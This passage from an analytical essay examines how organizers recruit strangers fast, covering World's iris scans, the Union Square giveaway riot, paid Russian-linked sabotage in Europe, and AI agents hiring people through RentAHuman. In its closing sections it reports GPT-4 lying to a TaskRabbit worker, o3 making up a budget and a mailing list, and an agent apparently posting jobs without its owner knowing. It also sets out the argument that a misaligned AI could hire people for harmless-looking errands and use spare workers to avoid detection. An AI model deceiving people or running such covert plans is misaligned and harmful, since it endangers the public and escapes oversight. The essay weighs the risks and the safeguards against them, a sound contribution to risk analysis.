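Each person had to reach an Orb, wait and have their eyes scanned. People didn't have to work together or come in a particular order, so World could give them all the same instructions. Unlike the balloon prize, the token was available to everyone who completed the scan, so people didn't have to wonder whether their team would win.

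But the number of machines limited how fast World could enroll people, so spending more on tokens would lengthen the lines without speeding up enrollment. If a scan took two minutes, one Orb running for ten hours a day could scan 300 people. Enrolling 300,000 people in ten days would take 100 Orbs, along with places to put them and staff to manage the lines.

A government can also find a physical operation easily. Officials can see a line of people outside a building that the organizer needs to keep open, whereas they may struggle to identify everyone who forwards a link.

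World was still expanding in 2026. In July, its foundation raised $52 million in a token sale led by the investment firm Pantera Capital, according to Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. The money was for spreading World's identity checks across services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World had also launched tools for banks.

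World's app was by then available in more than 150 countries, but people still had to visit an Orb, its scanning machine, to get the company's "Proof of Human", according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World can release an app in a new country almost immediately, but people there need an Orb within reach to be scanned.

This kind of identity check could also help other coordinators. If eye scans limit each person to one account, false-name attacks become harder, although people could still lend or sell their accounts. The check would also exclude anyone who is unwilling to be scanned or too far from a machine, so it is poorly suited to recruiting strangers quickly.

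### The Union Square giveaway

Kai Cenat, a 21-year-old streamer, drew a crowd without machines or local offices. He had about 6.5 million followers on Twitch, a live-video website, and millions more on YouTube and Instagram. In the first week of August 2023, he announced that he would give away game consoles and other equipment from a truck in New York's Union Square that Friday. Mollman (2023) reported in *How a 21-year-old influencer incited a riot in Manhattan* that he had neither obtained a permit nor told the police.

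A post by Cenat went viral at around 3 p.m. on Friday, according to *Influencer charged after chaos erupts in New York City's Union Square* (Katersky, Shapiro and Deliso, 2023). Mollman's report quotes Jeffrey Maddrey, the police department's highest-ranking uniformed officer, as saying the crowd grew "from 300 kids to a couple thousand kids in minutes".

The crowd gathered extremely fast, but the announcement had come several days earlier, so fans could plan to be nearby. The viral post may have brought others already in the area. The crowd's growth on Friday afternoon therefore doesn't show that Cenat could have drawn as many people with no notice. He had also spent years building his audience.

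Even 6,500 people would have been only one in a thousand of his Twitch followers. Most of the others presumably lived too far away, so the share among New Yorkers was higher. At the same overall rate, a person with 50,000 followers scattered in the same way would draw only about 50 people to a particular park.

The crowd soon became violent. People threw rocks and bottles, climbed on cars and took shovels and axes from a construction site. Gothamist reported that police sent several hundred officers to push the crowd out of the area. Police arrested 65 people, 30 of them juveniles, according to Katersky and colleagues. Khalifeh (2023) reported 66 arrests in *Gaming influencer Kai Cenat said he's 'beyond disappointed' after Union Square chaos*. Ambulances took six people to hospitals.

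The prizes made the crowd harder to manage. A police official believed Cenat had brought only a handful of PlayStation 5 consoles, in which case almost everyone would leave without one. The MIT team had also offered a few large rewards to thousands of people, but its recruits were spread across the country. In Union Square, every extra person made the park more crowded and reduced everyone else's chance of a prize, so people at the back had a reason to push toward the truck.

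Cenat could still speak to his fans during this because he was streaming live, apparently from inside the truck. But he had no list of who had come, no tickets, and no way to direct one part of the crowd without the rest hearing the same message. His group said afterwards that it had never experienced anything on that scale.

The same police official thought the event would probably have gone differently if Cenat had warned the department, and Cenat said he would make the "right calls" beforehand if he did it again. Barriers and officers at the entrances might well have prevented the violence, but the event would then have needed the city's permission, as lawful gatherings of that size usually do.

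Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2024. In return, Cenat and two codefendants apologized and paid restitution (Fortune, 2024). The total was $57,099, probably far more than the consoles had cost, and CBS News said it would cover damage to the landscaping and extra staff hours.

### Gathering people and directing them

An organizer can gather enough people at one place or website and still be unable to direct them. Directing them means getting particular people to do particular things, in a workable order, and changing their instructions when something goes wrong. Cenat gathered thousands of people but could direct almost none of them. The medical student's organization was far smaller, but he could change its plan mid-project and have people act on the change.

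| Case | What each person had to do | Time needed | What it relied on | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | Answer questions, at about 36 seconds each | 133 seconds for an answer, or 27 with workers standing by | Mechanical Turk | Software assigned each question |
| Flash organizations | Skilled work, about 35 hours on average | 14 minutes per hire after vetting, then six weeks of work | Upwork, vetted lists, leaders and team leads | Constant changes of plan |
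| World | Travel to an Orb for an iris scan | Limited by the number of machines | Tokens, Orbs and permission to operate | Lines for identical scans |
| Union Square | Travel to a park | Several days' notice, then a surge within minutes | A streamer with millions of followers | Almost none |

Strangers can sometimes be recruited quickly even when the task takes more effort. Upwork members accepted hours of skilled work within minutes, because they had joined the website to find such work and expected it to pay them. Thousands of New Yorkers traveled to a park for a small chance of getting a console. The slowest part of recruiting strangers is finding interested people and giving them a reason to trust the offer. Upwork had already done this for Valentine's leaders, and Cenat had done it himself over several years. A coordinator with money can pay to use a work platform right away, and could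 perhaps pay a celebrity to make an announcement, but can't quickly build an audience that trusts it.

The need for coordination affects scale more. The Nerdfighters' ten coordinators in the balloon hunt had contact details for about 2,000 people, or 200 each, and could text whoever was near a reported balloon. Checking a balloon takes one short instruction and a yes-or-no answer. The flash organizations needed a team lead for every three other workers because the workers depended on one another's results. At that ratio, directing 3,000 people would take more than 900 team leads, and the coordinator would have to find and supervise them too.

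The two ratios come from very different settings, and most physical jobs would fall somewhere between them. Moving 3,000 people from one street to another takes far fewer leaders than building an app, because everyone in the crowd does the same thing. It still takes some leaders, preferably people the crowd can see and recognize. Organizers would have to recruit them and assign each a section of the crowd before everyone arrived, which uses up part of the lead time.

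Dividing a project into separate errands reduces the need for direction. One person can buy a component and another can deliver it without meeting. A single coordinator, either a person or an AI agent using a marketplace built for such agents, can send out many errands at once. But someone has to know the errands in advance, and the Stanford group's earlier teams failed at open-ended work for this reason. A plan that depends on parts arriving in order can also stall when one courier doesn't turn up.

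The card-game makers needed people to try their game in person, so they hired one playtesting lead online. She mailed test decks to other recruits, who invited friends to game nights and recorded what happened, and then she summarized the results. The makers dealt with one person, and the guests came because a friend had asked them. This arrangement got strangers in several homes to do something physical without the makers meeting any of them, but it had to wait for the mail and for evenings when people were free.

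## Recruiting strangers for harmful work

Nobody who took a job on Upwork or went to Union Square for a game console agreed to hurt anyone. After the balloon hunt, DARPA left open whether greed could also drive recruitment when a task "serves an ill-purpose", and hoped there would be "significant transmission friction" in such cases.

DARPA reasoned that inviting friends to join something amounts to endorsing it, and the MIT team reasoned similarly when it guessed that its scheme needed a good cause. Someone might accept a shameful job but not want friends to hear about it. If so, a bad purpose would hurt recruitment mainly by lowering the branching factor. If the MIT team's estimate of 0.89 were halved, each person who starts a chain would lead to fewer than two participants in total, instead of about nine.

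Since 2022, a wave of sabotage and hired violence in Europe has shown that some strangers will do serious harm for money. These cases are much weaker evidence about whether those strangers recruit others.

### Sabotage and violence for hire

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of Russian-linked incidents in Europe before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024. Low-level recruits and local criminals have largely replaced them. Russia denies waging such a campaign, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the accusation again in September 2026.

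Criminal networks hire people in a similar way. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes young people who carry out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on instructions from someone far away. Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force against this in April 2025. In its first year, the task force made 280 arrests (Associated Press, *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*, 2026) and identified more than 1,400 people (Euronews, 2026). The second figure covers people with some link to the violence-for-hire trade, including recruiters, not only those willing to attack someone.

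Several research institutes count the Russian cases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington keeps the narrowest list, which Jones (2025) used in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* to show that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC include foiled plots, surveillance and vandalism (ICCT, *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, 2026). The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarizes the most recent figures, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London published in November 2026.

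| Who counted | Period | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2022 to 2024 | Arson and serious sabotage | 48 |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | Attacks and plots, including minor ones | 151 |
| IISS | October 2025 to September 2026 | All Russian-linked operations | About 90 |
| German authorities | 2025 | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany | 320 |

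The IISS percentages imply a total of about 90 incidents, since 14 arson attacks made up 16% of the total and 11 incidents involving explosives made up 12%. The same calculation gives about 100 for the year before. The total therefore fell slightly, but sabotage rose by 16%, arson doubled, and incidents involving explosives rose from four to 11.

These numbers are small for a whole continent. Even in the busiest period IISS identified, September to December 2025, it recorded 61 incidents, or one every two days.

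### Deciding who was responsible

The counts depend heavily on attribution. ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany over four years to Russia, while the German authorities suspected 320 sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. Investigators rarely identify the people responsible, so some of the 320 may have been ordinary vandalism, and others may have been the work of paid recruits who were never caught. For this reason, *Testing the waters* (2025), by the conflict-mapping organization ACLED, warns that its "suspected Russian activity" label doesn't attribute an event to Russia.

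Governments also differ in how readily they accuse Russia. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a report by the British defense think tank RUSI, found that countries on NATO's eastern flank do so sooner and more explicitly than many in Western Europe. Poland blamed Russian intelligence within days of an explosion that damaged the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025. It took a year to do so after a fire in May 2024 destroyed Marywilska 44, a Warsaw shopping complex with about 1,400 shops and other outlets. Poland leads ICCT's list with 31 incidents, partly because it is the main supply route to Ukraine and perhaps also because it is quick to accuse Russia.

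Recent totals are too low because investigations take a long time. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in February 2026, 29 took place before the second half of 2025.

Convictions are the firmest evidence. In October 2025, a Polish court convicted three Ukrainians over sabotage in Poland and the Baltic states, and on the same day a Lithuanian court sentenced another for setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius. A British court jailed Dylan Earl for 17 years over an arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. It is harder to prove who ordered a fire than who lit it, but Russian officers' carelessness has often helped investigators link the two, according to *Russia's low-level agents*, a statistical study of 145 people who worked for those officers.

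### Who took the jobs, and for how much

Most of these 145 people were men, typically in their mid-thirties. Of the 172 perpetrators on ICCT's list, 11 were under 18, the youngest 16, and 14 were aged 18 to 21. Teenagers therefore play a smaller part in the Russian cases than in the criminal cases Europol describes. The largest group on the list is people from former Soviet countries, mostly in their thirties to fifties and often unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. About a quarter of the 172 had criminal records.

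The pay was low. RUSI reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. About half of the perpetrators in ICCT's data traveled to another country for the job, and most of those who did received only a few hundred euros. One participant in a RUSI workshop said Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the study, called sabotage "surprisingly cheap" in an interview quoted in RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026).

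Some recruits did not receive what they were promised. The 18-year-old who burned the IKEA store had been promised €10,000 and received a used car. There is no sign that a reputation for cheating has reduced the supply of recruits, even though the MIT team's scheme depended on people believing they would be paid. This is perhaps because new recruits have no way to ask previous ones.

These sums also understate the cost of a completed attack, because they exclude the wages of the officers and intermediaries who manage recruits and the money spent on people who took an advance and did nothing.

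### Money and moral reluctance

Money alone is clearly enough to recruit some people. ICCT considers it by far the most important motive, and could establish pro-Kremlin views for only 26 of the 172. Most of those 26 were also willing to take payment, often several thousand euros. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money was the main motive in about 95% of cases in Poland.

Defendants may exaggerate their financial motives, since a man on trial for arson has good reason to say he needed the money rather than that he supports Russia. But even if half of them were lying, many people with no interest in the cause would still have set fires for it.

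Some cases are little evidence of whether recruits will overcome moral reluctance, because the recruits didn't know what they were doing. IISS notes that people may carry a package without knowing its contents or the purpose of the job. Arson and assault are better evidence, because people who commit them know they are causing harm.

Nobody counts the people who refuse, and this is the main gap in the evidence. A recruiter might find one willing arsonist among ten people or among 10,000, and the court case would look the same. The friction DARPA hoped for could therefore be very strong and still allow a small but steady number of attacks. It would also be hard to tell whether people refused out of moral reluctance, fear of prison, or doubt that a stranger would pay.

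A network of Russian-backed online channels offered £2,500 to anyone in Britain who burned a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism at mosques. ICCT links the network to graffiti at several Islamic sites in London in January 2025, but mentions no burned police vehicle. People may have been more willing to commit the less serious crime, even for much less money, but one campaign isn't enough to establish that.

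The MIT team's guess about friends looks too optimistic in its strongest form, since some people do bring friends into a crime. ICCT found that friends played a crucial role in recruiting the youngest perpetrators, and that roughly 90% of all 172 perpetrators acted with at least one other person. But DARPA had asked about recruitment that keeps spreading from one person to the next, and a teenager bringing along a friend isn't evidence of that. Neither ICCT nor RUSI describes a long chain of recruits or provides the data needed to calculate a branching factor.

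### How often the work failed

An earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count gives the best available figure for failed plots. According to the German broadcaster DW, it covered 110 acts between January 2022 and July 2025, of which perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21 (19%).

The true failure rate is almost certainly higher. The researchers thought the number of foiled plots was probably "significantly higher", because intelligence services don't always announce them. If the services had disclosed only one foiled plot in three, the real number would be 63, and the failure rate would be 41%. No count can include people who accepted a job and didn't turn up. Investigators may also never connect some successful attacks to Russia, which would make the true failure rate lower.

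An attack that goes ahead may also achieve little. In September 2024, two pairs of men tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine, and the second pair couldn't get it to catch fire. The people who blew up the Polish railway track in November 2025 wanted to derail a train but failed. Richterova argues in RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* that relying on amateurs risks "operational dysfunction", in which a bungled job leads to a more serious confrontation than anyone intended.

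Arrests are common. Of the 29 incidents IISS recorded in Poland in the year to September 2026, 16 ended in arrests, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). But most of the people arrested are replaceable, and the officers who gave the orders are usually out of reach in Russia.

How much these failures matter depends on what the organizer wants. RUSI's workshop participants pointed out that even a failed attack can frighten people, tie up the police and show how quickly the police respond. The campaign has so far failed in its larger aim. IISS found that it had neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor persuaded governments to abandon Kyiv, while European defense spending grew by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

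An organizer who needs one particular result is much less likely to succeed than one who only wants to cause trouble. Suppose a plan has five steps, each depending on the one before. If each step succeeds 81% of the time, as the published count implies, the plan works about 35% of the time. With a 59% success rate per step, it works about 7% of the time.

Recruits may be getting more skilled. IISS reports that a growing number of semi-skilled recruits use more complex methods, including homemade explosives. But skilled people are harder to replace after an arrest.

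### What the known cases leave out

Researchers can study only recruits who have been identified, most of whom were caught. This makes recruits look clumsier than they are and distorts other findings in less obvious ways.

Schuurman (2026) found in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* that more than a third of the 145 people had taken part in several operations, and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. This partly contradicts the popular image of the "disposable" agent who is hired once and then dropped. The true share of repeat recruits is probably lower, though, because someone who does five jobs has five chances of being caught, and so is more likely to appear in the data than someone who does one job and stops.

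The finding that about 90% acted with others has the same problem. One arrest in a group can lead police to the rest, while a person working alone has no accomplices to identify them.

Handlers' reuse of recruits also suggests that new volunteers take time to find, or that someone who has already done a job is worth more than a new volunteer. If a handler could replace any recruit within an hour at no cost, he or she would have little reason to go back to the same people and risk that police were watching them.

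### A steady supply, but small groups

There is fairly strong evidence that willing strangers are always available. The Russian campaign has lasted more than four years despite many arrests and well-publicized prison sentences. In November 2026, Britain's defense ministry and its domestic intelligence agency, MI5, were still warning companies that supply Ukraine about it. About 95% of the perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Europol calls hired violence "accessible" and "scalable".

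It may be scalable in the number of separate jobs, but there is little evidence that it is scalable in the size of any one job. These are among the largest groups in the published cases:

| Case | People |
|---|---|
| Fire-starting parcels sent from Lithuania, 2024 | At least 20 charged |
| Vandalism in Paris and Berlin, up to 2025 | 11 arrested, and one more still at large |
| Damage to the cars of an Estonian minister and a journalist | 10 recruited |

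The parcel plot shows the most impressive coordination of these cases. Packages sent from Vilnius went off at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that at least 20 people were charged in Lithuania and Poland, while RUSI mentions 15 under investigation by a joint international team. By either count, the plot took a small organization rather than a crowd. The vandals in Paris and Berlin were all Serbians, and the twelfth member had reportedly trained them in Serbia, which is very different from directing strangers by message.

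MIT's largest recruitment tree had 602 people, about 30 times as many as prosecutors charged over the parcels. No published case comes close to someone assembling a large, coordinated group within hours to do harm. The counts rarely include how long it took to recruit each person. An attack every two days doesn't mean that finding a recruit takes two days, because handlers may have been trying to recruit dozens of people at once.

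Hired violence also seems to need a lot of recruiters. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* reports that Europol's task force arrested 84 recruiters in its first six months, as well as 63 people who had carried out or planned the violence, 40 who had helped in other ways and six who had ordered it. Under the MIT scheme, by contrast, four organizers gathered thousands of people. The task force was specifically looking for recruiters, so the true ratio is surely lower than four recruiters for every three attackers. But if one recruiter could easily supply hundreds of attackers, police would probably have found many more attackers.

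This evidence doesn't rule out a larger group. Russian intelligence may never have tried to recruit 300 people at once, because it wants to be able to deny involvement, and a gathering that size for one attack would be hard to deny and easy for an informer to betray. An organizer who didn't need secrecy, or who could hide the purpose by giving each person a harmless-looking errand, would face different limits, which can't be inferred from the European cases.

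## AI systems as coordinators of human work

The networks behind hired violence in Europe use many recruiters to find candidates, agree on a price and pass on instructions. AI agents can now do all three for ordinary errands. These systems take actions themselves, such as browsing websites or sending messages, instead of only answering questions.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had claimed to have a vision impairment and persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's actions there.

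Consumers can now buy access to AI agents that act on websites themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to the article, Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Some agents apparently write to strangers too. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier published a message whose sender described itself as an AI agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or forge documents. Such a message costs almost nothing to send, but getting the recipient to act on it is harder. Most of the evidence on getting recipients to act comes from one website.

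### Many profiles, little recorded work

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, it works much like TaskRabbit, except that software can search for workers, book them and pay them from a digital wallet. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate. The person or agent posting a task states what proof the worker must send back, and the website holds the payment until the poster approves the proof.

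RentAHuman's sign-ups were very fast at first but later slowed. Its founder claims 500,000 users joined in two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. The company's count had reached 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and RentAHuman listed over 787,000 profiles in December. It added about 11,000 profiles in those five months, fewer than it gained on an average day at the start if the founder's figure is right.

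Many of the profiles may not be separate people. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarizes an investigation of the site by the German newspaper Die Zeit. In February the researcher Christopher Helm downloaded the site's data, which had no password protection. More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest listed no skills or other details, which would leave at most about 33,000 usable profiles. Every profile showed zero bookings. This evidence is second-hand, and Artificial Studio used the story to advertise the AI tools it sells.

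*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 posted tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Together these had 12,049 places for workers, as a single task can have hundreds.

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles, December 2026 | Over 787,000 | RentAHuman |
| Distinct profiles, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Artificial Studio, citing Die Zeit |
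| Places for workers, February 2026 | 12,049 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Places filled | 295 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Tasks marked completed | 37 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Completed tasks with at least one place filled | 2 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| Bookings shown on profiles | 0 | Artificial Studio, citing Die Zeit |

The 295 filled places are 2.4% of the total, although another of the paper's tables gives 0.8%. Nine tasks, mostly campaigns to get attention on social media, account for 194 of the filled places. The zero bookings may be consistent with these figures, because a client can book a worker directly from a profile, whereas the 295 places went to workers who had applied for posted tasks.

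The 35 "completed" tasks with no worker listed are harder to explain. Either the website didn't record the workers, or the posters closed the tasks without formally hiring anyone. The researchers suspect that some posters got the work for free. One researcher applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for tasks himself and had earned nothing after two days.

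By 31 May the market had grown, but it was still small compared with the number of profiles. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. After he removed advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, 779 tasks remained, or roughly one for every thousand profiles. Posters had cancelled 404 of these, though some may have done so after getting what they wanted. YeckehZaare couldn't see whether anyone had finished or been paid for any of the work, and RentAHuman's home page doesn't list the number of completed tasks. The two rival marketplaces he checked had four listings between them in August.

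Even the company's revenue doesn't show that people were being hired. The founder claimed $20,000 a month after two weeks, but Artificial Studio says workers could pay $10 a month for a "verified" profile, so 2,000 workers paying that fee could account for all of it.

Many people were still willing to do the work. The paper gives two totals for applications to the February tasks, 29,953 and 50,953, and even the lower one is more than two for every place. A typical task had 29 applications, and the median offer was $25. The website had plenty of applicants but too few posters who hired and paid. A coordinator who intended to pay could probably have filled most of the places, at least for the nine tasks in ten that people could do from anywhere. Jobs at a particular address may be harder to fill because the network may have nobody nearby.

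### What the agents asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 February tasks arrived through connections meant for programs rather than through the web page. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. People can also use these connections, directly or with a simple script, so AI agents may not have posted all 99. Agents can also use the web page, so 99 could be too low.

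The website's labels don't settle whether the posters were people or AI agents. The website described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a program. In May, 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks had a label linking them to an agent or bot, but those 72 appeared under only 20 names.

Some of the tasks show what an agent can ask of a stranger:

- An account called Clawdia wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.
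- One called Claude offered $10 for photographs of a glacier, with location data.
- A system called GroundAssist asked people to telephone an organization and type in what they learned. The answers went straight back to a program.
- An account called Cursor Agent, apparently working inside a programmer's code editor, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer knowing.

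Three-quarters of the agent-labeled tasks in May required doing something in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human-labeled tasks. A few busy accounts could have produced that difference. It is unknown whether anyone carried out these errands, so the requests are evidence of what agents ask for, but not of whether the method works.

Rogers's experience suggests that an AI agent's ability to send unlimited messages isn't always an advantage. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and e-mailed him as well. He wrote that this gave him "the ick".

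Agents may get help much faster with knowledge work. Y Combinator also lists Humwork, whose founders say it connects an agent to a human expert in under 30 seconds. The company's figure is plausible if the experts are already waiting, as the paid standby workers were in the Mechanical Turk experiments.

### Two parties in San Francisco

The best-documented cases of AI agents gathering people come from the AI Village, a project in which agents built on different companies' models share a chat room and pursue goals over weeks. The organization AI Digest runs the project and publishes what happens.

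In 2025, four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to a San Francisco park on 18 June. The agents worked about two hours a day for several weeks, writing the story, making slides, building a sign-up form and a website, and promoting the event on Twitter.

The four agents spent much of the time failing to book a venue. They sent eight e-mails to venues in 26 days. OpenAI's o3 had made up a budget, which the others treated as real until one venue quoted $7,500 and there was no money. AI Digest's staff eventually told the agents to stop looking and choose a park. Then o3 told the others about a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. All four agents searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real.

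People did what the agents couldn't. A visitor to the chat room offered to make a phone call, AI Digest provided someone to stream the event, and a volunteer named Larissa Schiavo answered a tweet and ran the event on the day.

A year later, newer agents took six days to organize a second event. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* gives the details in an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. More than 70 people said they would attend the event on 13 June 2026, and 15 came.

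| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from goal to event | Several weeks | Six days |
| Venue | A public park, after the search failed | A paid hall, one of two that Schiavo suggested |
| Said they would come | Not known | More than 70 |
| Came | 23 | 15 |
| People's work | Hosting, streaming, fixing problems | Signing the rental agreement, shopping, printing, setting up, hosting |

The agents had clearly improved. They wrote the running order, prepared printed signs, rehearsed, and built an app that let guests put messages on a screen. One agent noticed that the address they were about to print had the wrong street number. But much of the time saved was due to Schiavo, who was assigned to help from the start. She solved the venue problem in an afternoon by offering two places she knew.

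The second event was better planned than the first but drew fewer people. Many of the early sign-ups came after AI Digest sent its newsletter to people who already knew the project, so the guests were not quite strangers.

The agents also struggled to run the event live. When Schiavo gave the cue for the welcome, one agent took 69 seconds to respond because it was reorganizing its memory. Another missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth and a blank white rectangle.

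Agent-run shops have divided the work in the same way. In Anthropic's 2025 Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. The model set prices, ordered stock and answered customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. After their first party, AI Digest's agents each opened a merchandise store online, where most of the physical work is avoided.

### The argument that an AI could hire the hands it lacks

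Some AI-risk writers worry that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, could get people to act for them. In response to the common objection that such a system would be stuck inside a computer, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that it would need only one person whom it could pay, blackmail or fool into doing a physical job. Holden Karnofsky added in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a great many copies of one system could run at once and recruit human allies.

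The case for using AI systems as coordinators is strongest for supervision. Complicated work by strangers usually needs many managers, about one for every three other workers in the flash organizations. Instead of hiring managers, an AI system could run hundreds of copies of itself, each talking to a few workers at any hour and in any language. This would largely remove the limit on coordination that a human organizer faces.

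A system that could hold so many conversations could also divide a plan into errands that look harmless. Someone asked to collect a parcel sees no moral reason to refuse if nothing about it seems wrong. Workers on RentAHuman don't have to meet whoever hires them, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only the description of their own task. They also note that the site is open to anyone, and that holding payments in escrow means neither side has to trust the other much.

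Unreliable people are less of an obstacle if the coordinator can afford to hire extra people. A five-step plan with one stranger per step, each succeeding 59% of the time, works about 7% of the time. With 15 people instead of five, three working independently on each step, at least one person succeeds at any given step 93% of the time, and the whole plan works about 70% of the time.

Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish such a system from a person who uses an agent to commit fraud and from an agent that an outsider has hijacked. They saw direct evidence only of people misusing the website. They also saw hints of an agent exceeding what its owner wanted, such as the code editor's job postings, but couldn't rule out that a person was behind them.

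### Replies

Identity checks stopped the agents of 2025 fairly often. Some websites required a phone number, others showed picture puzzles the agents couldn't solve, and the Claude models tended to hesitate before ticking a box that said they weren't robots. Marketplaces for agents remove these barriers on purpose. Agents that use them still leave a trail to a person because, as JURIST notes, a company or developer is usually behind the agent and the law doesn't recognize an AI as the one doing the hiring. That trail helps the police afterwards, but it does much less to stop an agent from misusing an account its owner opened honestly.

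Platforms can also screen tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any task that moves the conversation to another messaging service, which would have caught 52 of the 303 tasks with only one mistake. They wrote the rules after reading those same tasks, so accuracy on new tasks would be lower, and they expect careful posters to get around the rules by rewording. Such rules catch crude fraud but can't catch a harmless errand with a harmful purpose, which is the case the AI-risk argument depends on.

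Publicity is a better safeguard against large projects than against small ones. Both groups of researchers read RentAHuman's listings without logging in, as anyone could have. A system that needs 3,000 people in a city has to advertise widely, and somebody will ask about the project, whereas a post for one courier can go unnoticed among the others.

Hired people can also report the job. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and 26% with 15. Hiring spare workers to make a plan more reliable therefore also raises the risk of exposure. The 2% is only an illustration, and for an errand that looks innocent the chance could be close to zero.

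People can also exploit an agent's openness. Visitors to the AI Village's chat room distracted the agents with requests to write e-mails about budgerigars and look at pictures of cats. A worker who realizes that a language model is managing the work might try to persuade it to pay for work they haven't done.

Verification seems to me the coordinator's hardest problem and the weakest point in the calculation about spare workers. The coordinator has to determine which of the three people did the job. RentAHuman's posters rely on evidence that workers send. In May, 37% of tasks asked for photographs and 11% for proof of location. Such evidence is now easy to fake, and the coat hanger case shows that an agent can misread even a genuine photograph. The three attempts also aren't independent if the instructions are wrong. All four agents in 2025 treated the missing mailing list as real because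 each had copied the claim into its memory, and a thousand copies of one model could share a mistake in the same way.

Someone can also switch off an AI coordinator. On the day of the 2026 party, the organizers lost Claude Fable 5, which had built much of the guests' app, because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export-control order. The other organizers continued without it. A developer that discovered a plan in progress could similarly shut down every copy on its own servers, but not copies running elsewhere.

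### Whether the balloon hunt supports the argument

Yudkowsky wrote a year before the balloon hunt, and Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman with services that solve bot tests, sell fake accounts or trade in illegal goods, so their arguments don't rest on the hunt. The hunt is still a tempting comparison, because four people with a website and a promise of money recruited thousands of strangers in a day and a half.

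The MIT team met almost none of its recruits in 2009 and organized them mostly through personal links and a payment rule. An AI system could do the same. But the recruits chose for themselves what to do, and nearly all of them did nothing that the team could observe. The team never had to get a particular person to a particular place. It also had a famous name and a week of national news coverage, neither of which an AI system acting secretly could use.

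RentAHuman is a closer comparison for AI coordination than MIT's effort, and its sign-ups grew even faster. Most posters hired nobody, so its record is too limited to show what a determined and well-funded agent could achieve. The European sabotage cases, in which the recruiters were human, are better evidence than either of people's willingness to do harm.

### The work of 2009, done today

Agents could now take over most of the desk work in a balloon hunt.

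| Job | Who did it in 2009 | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|
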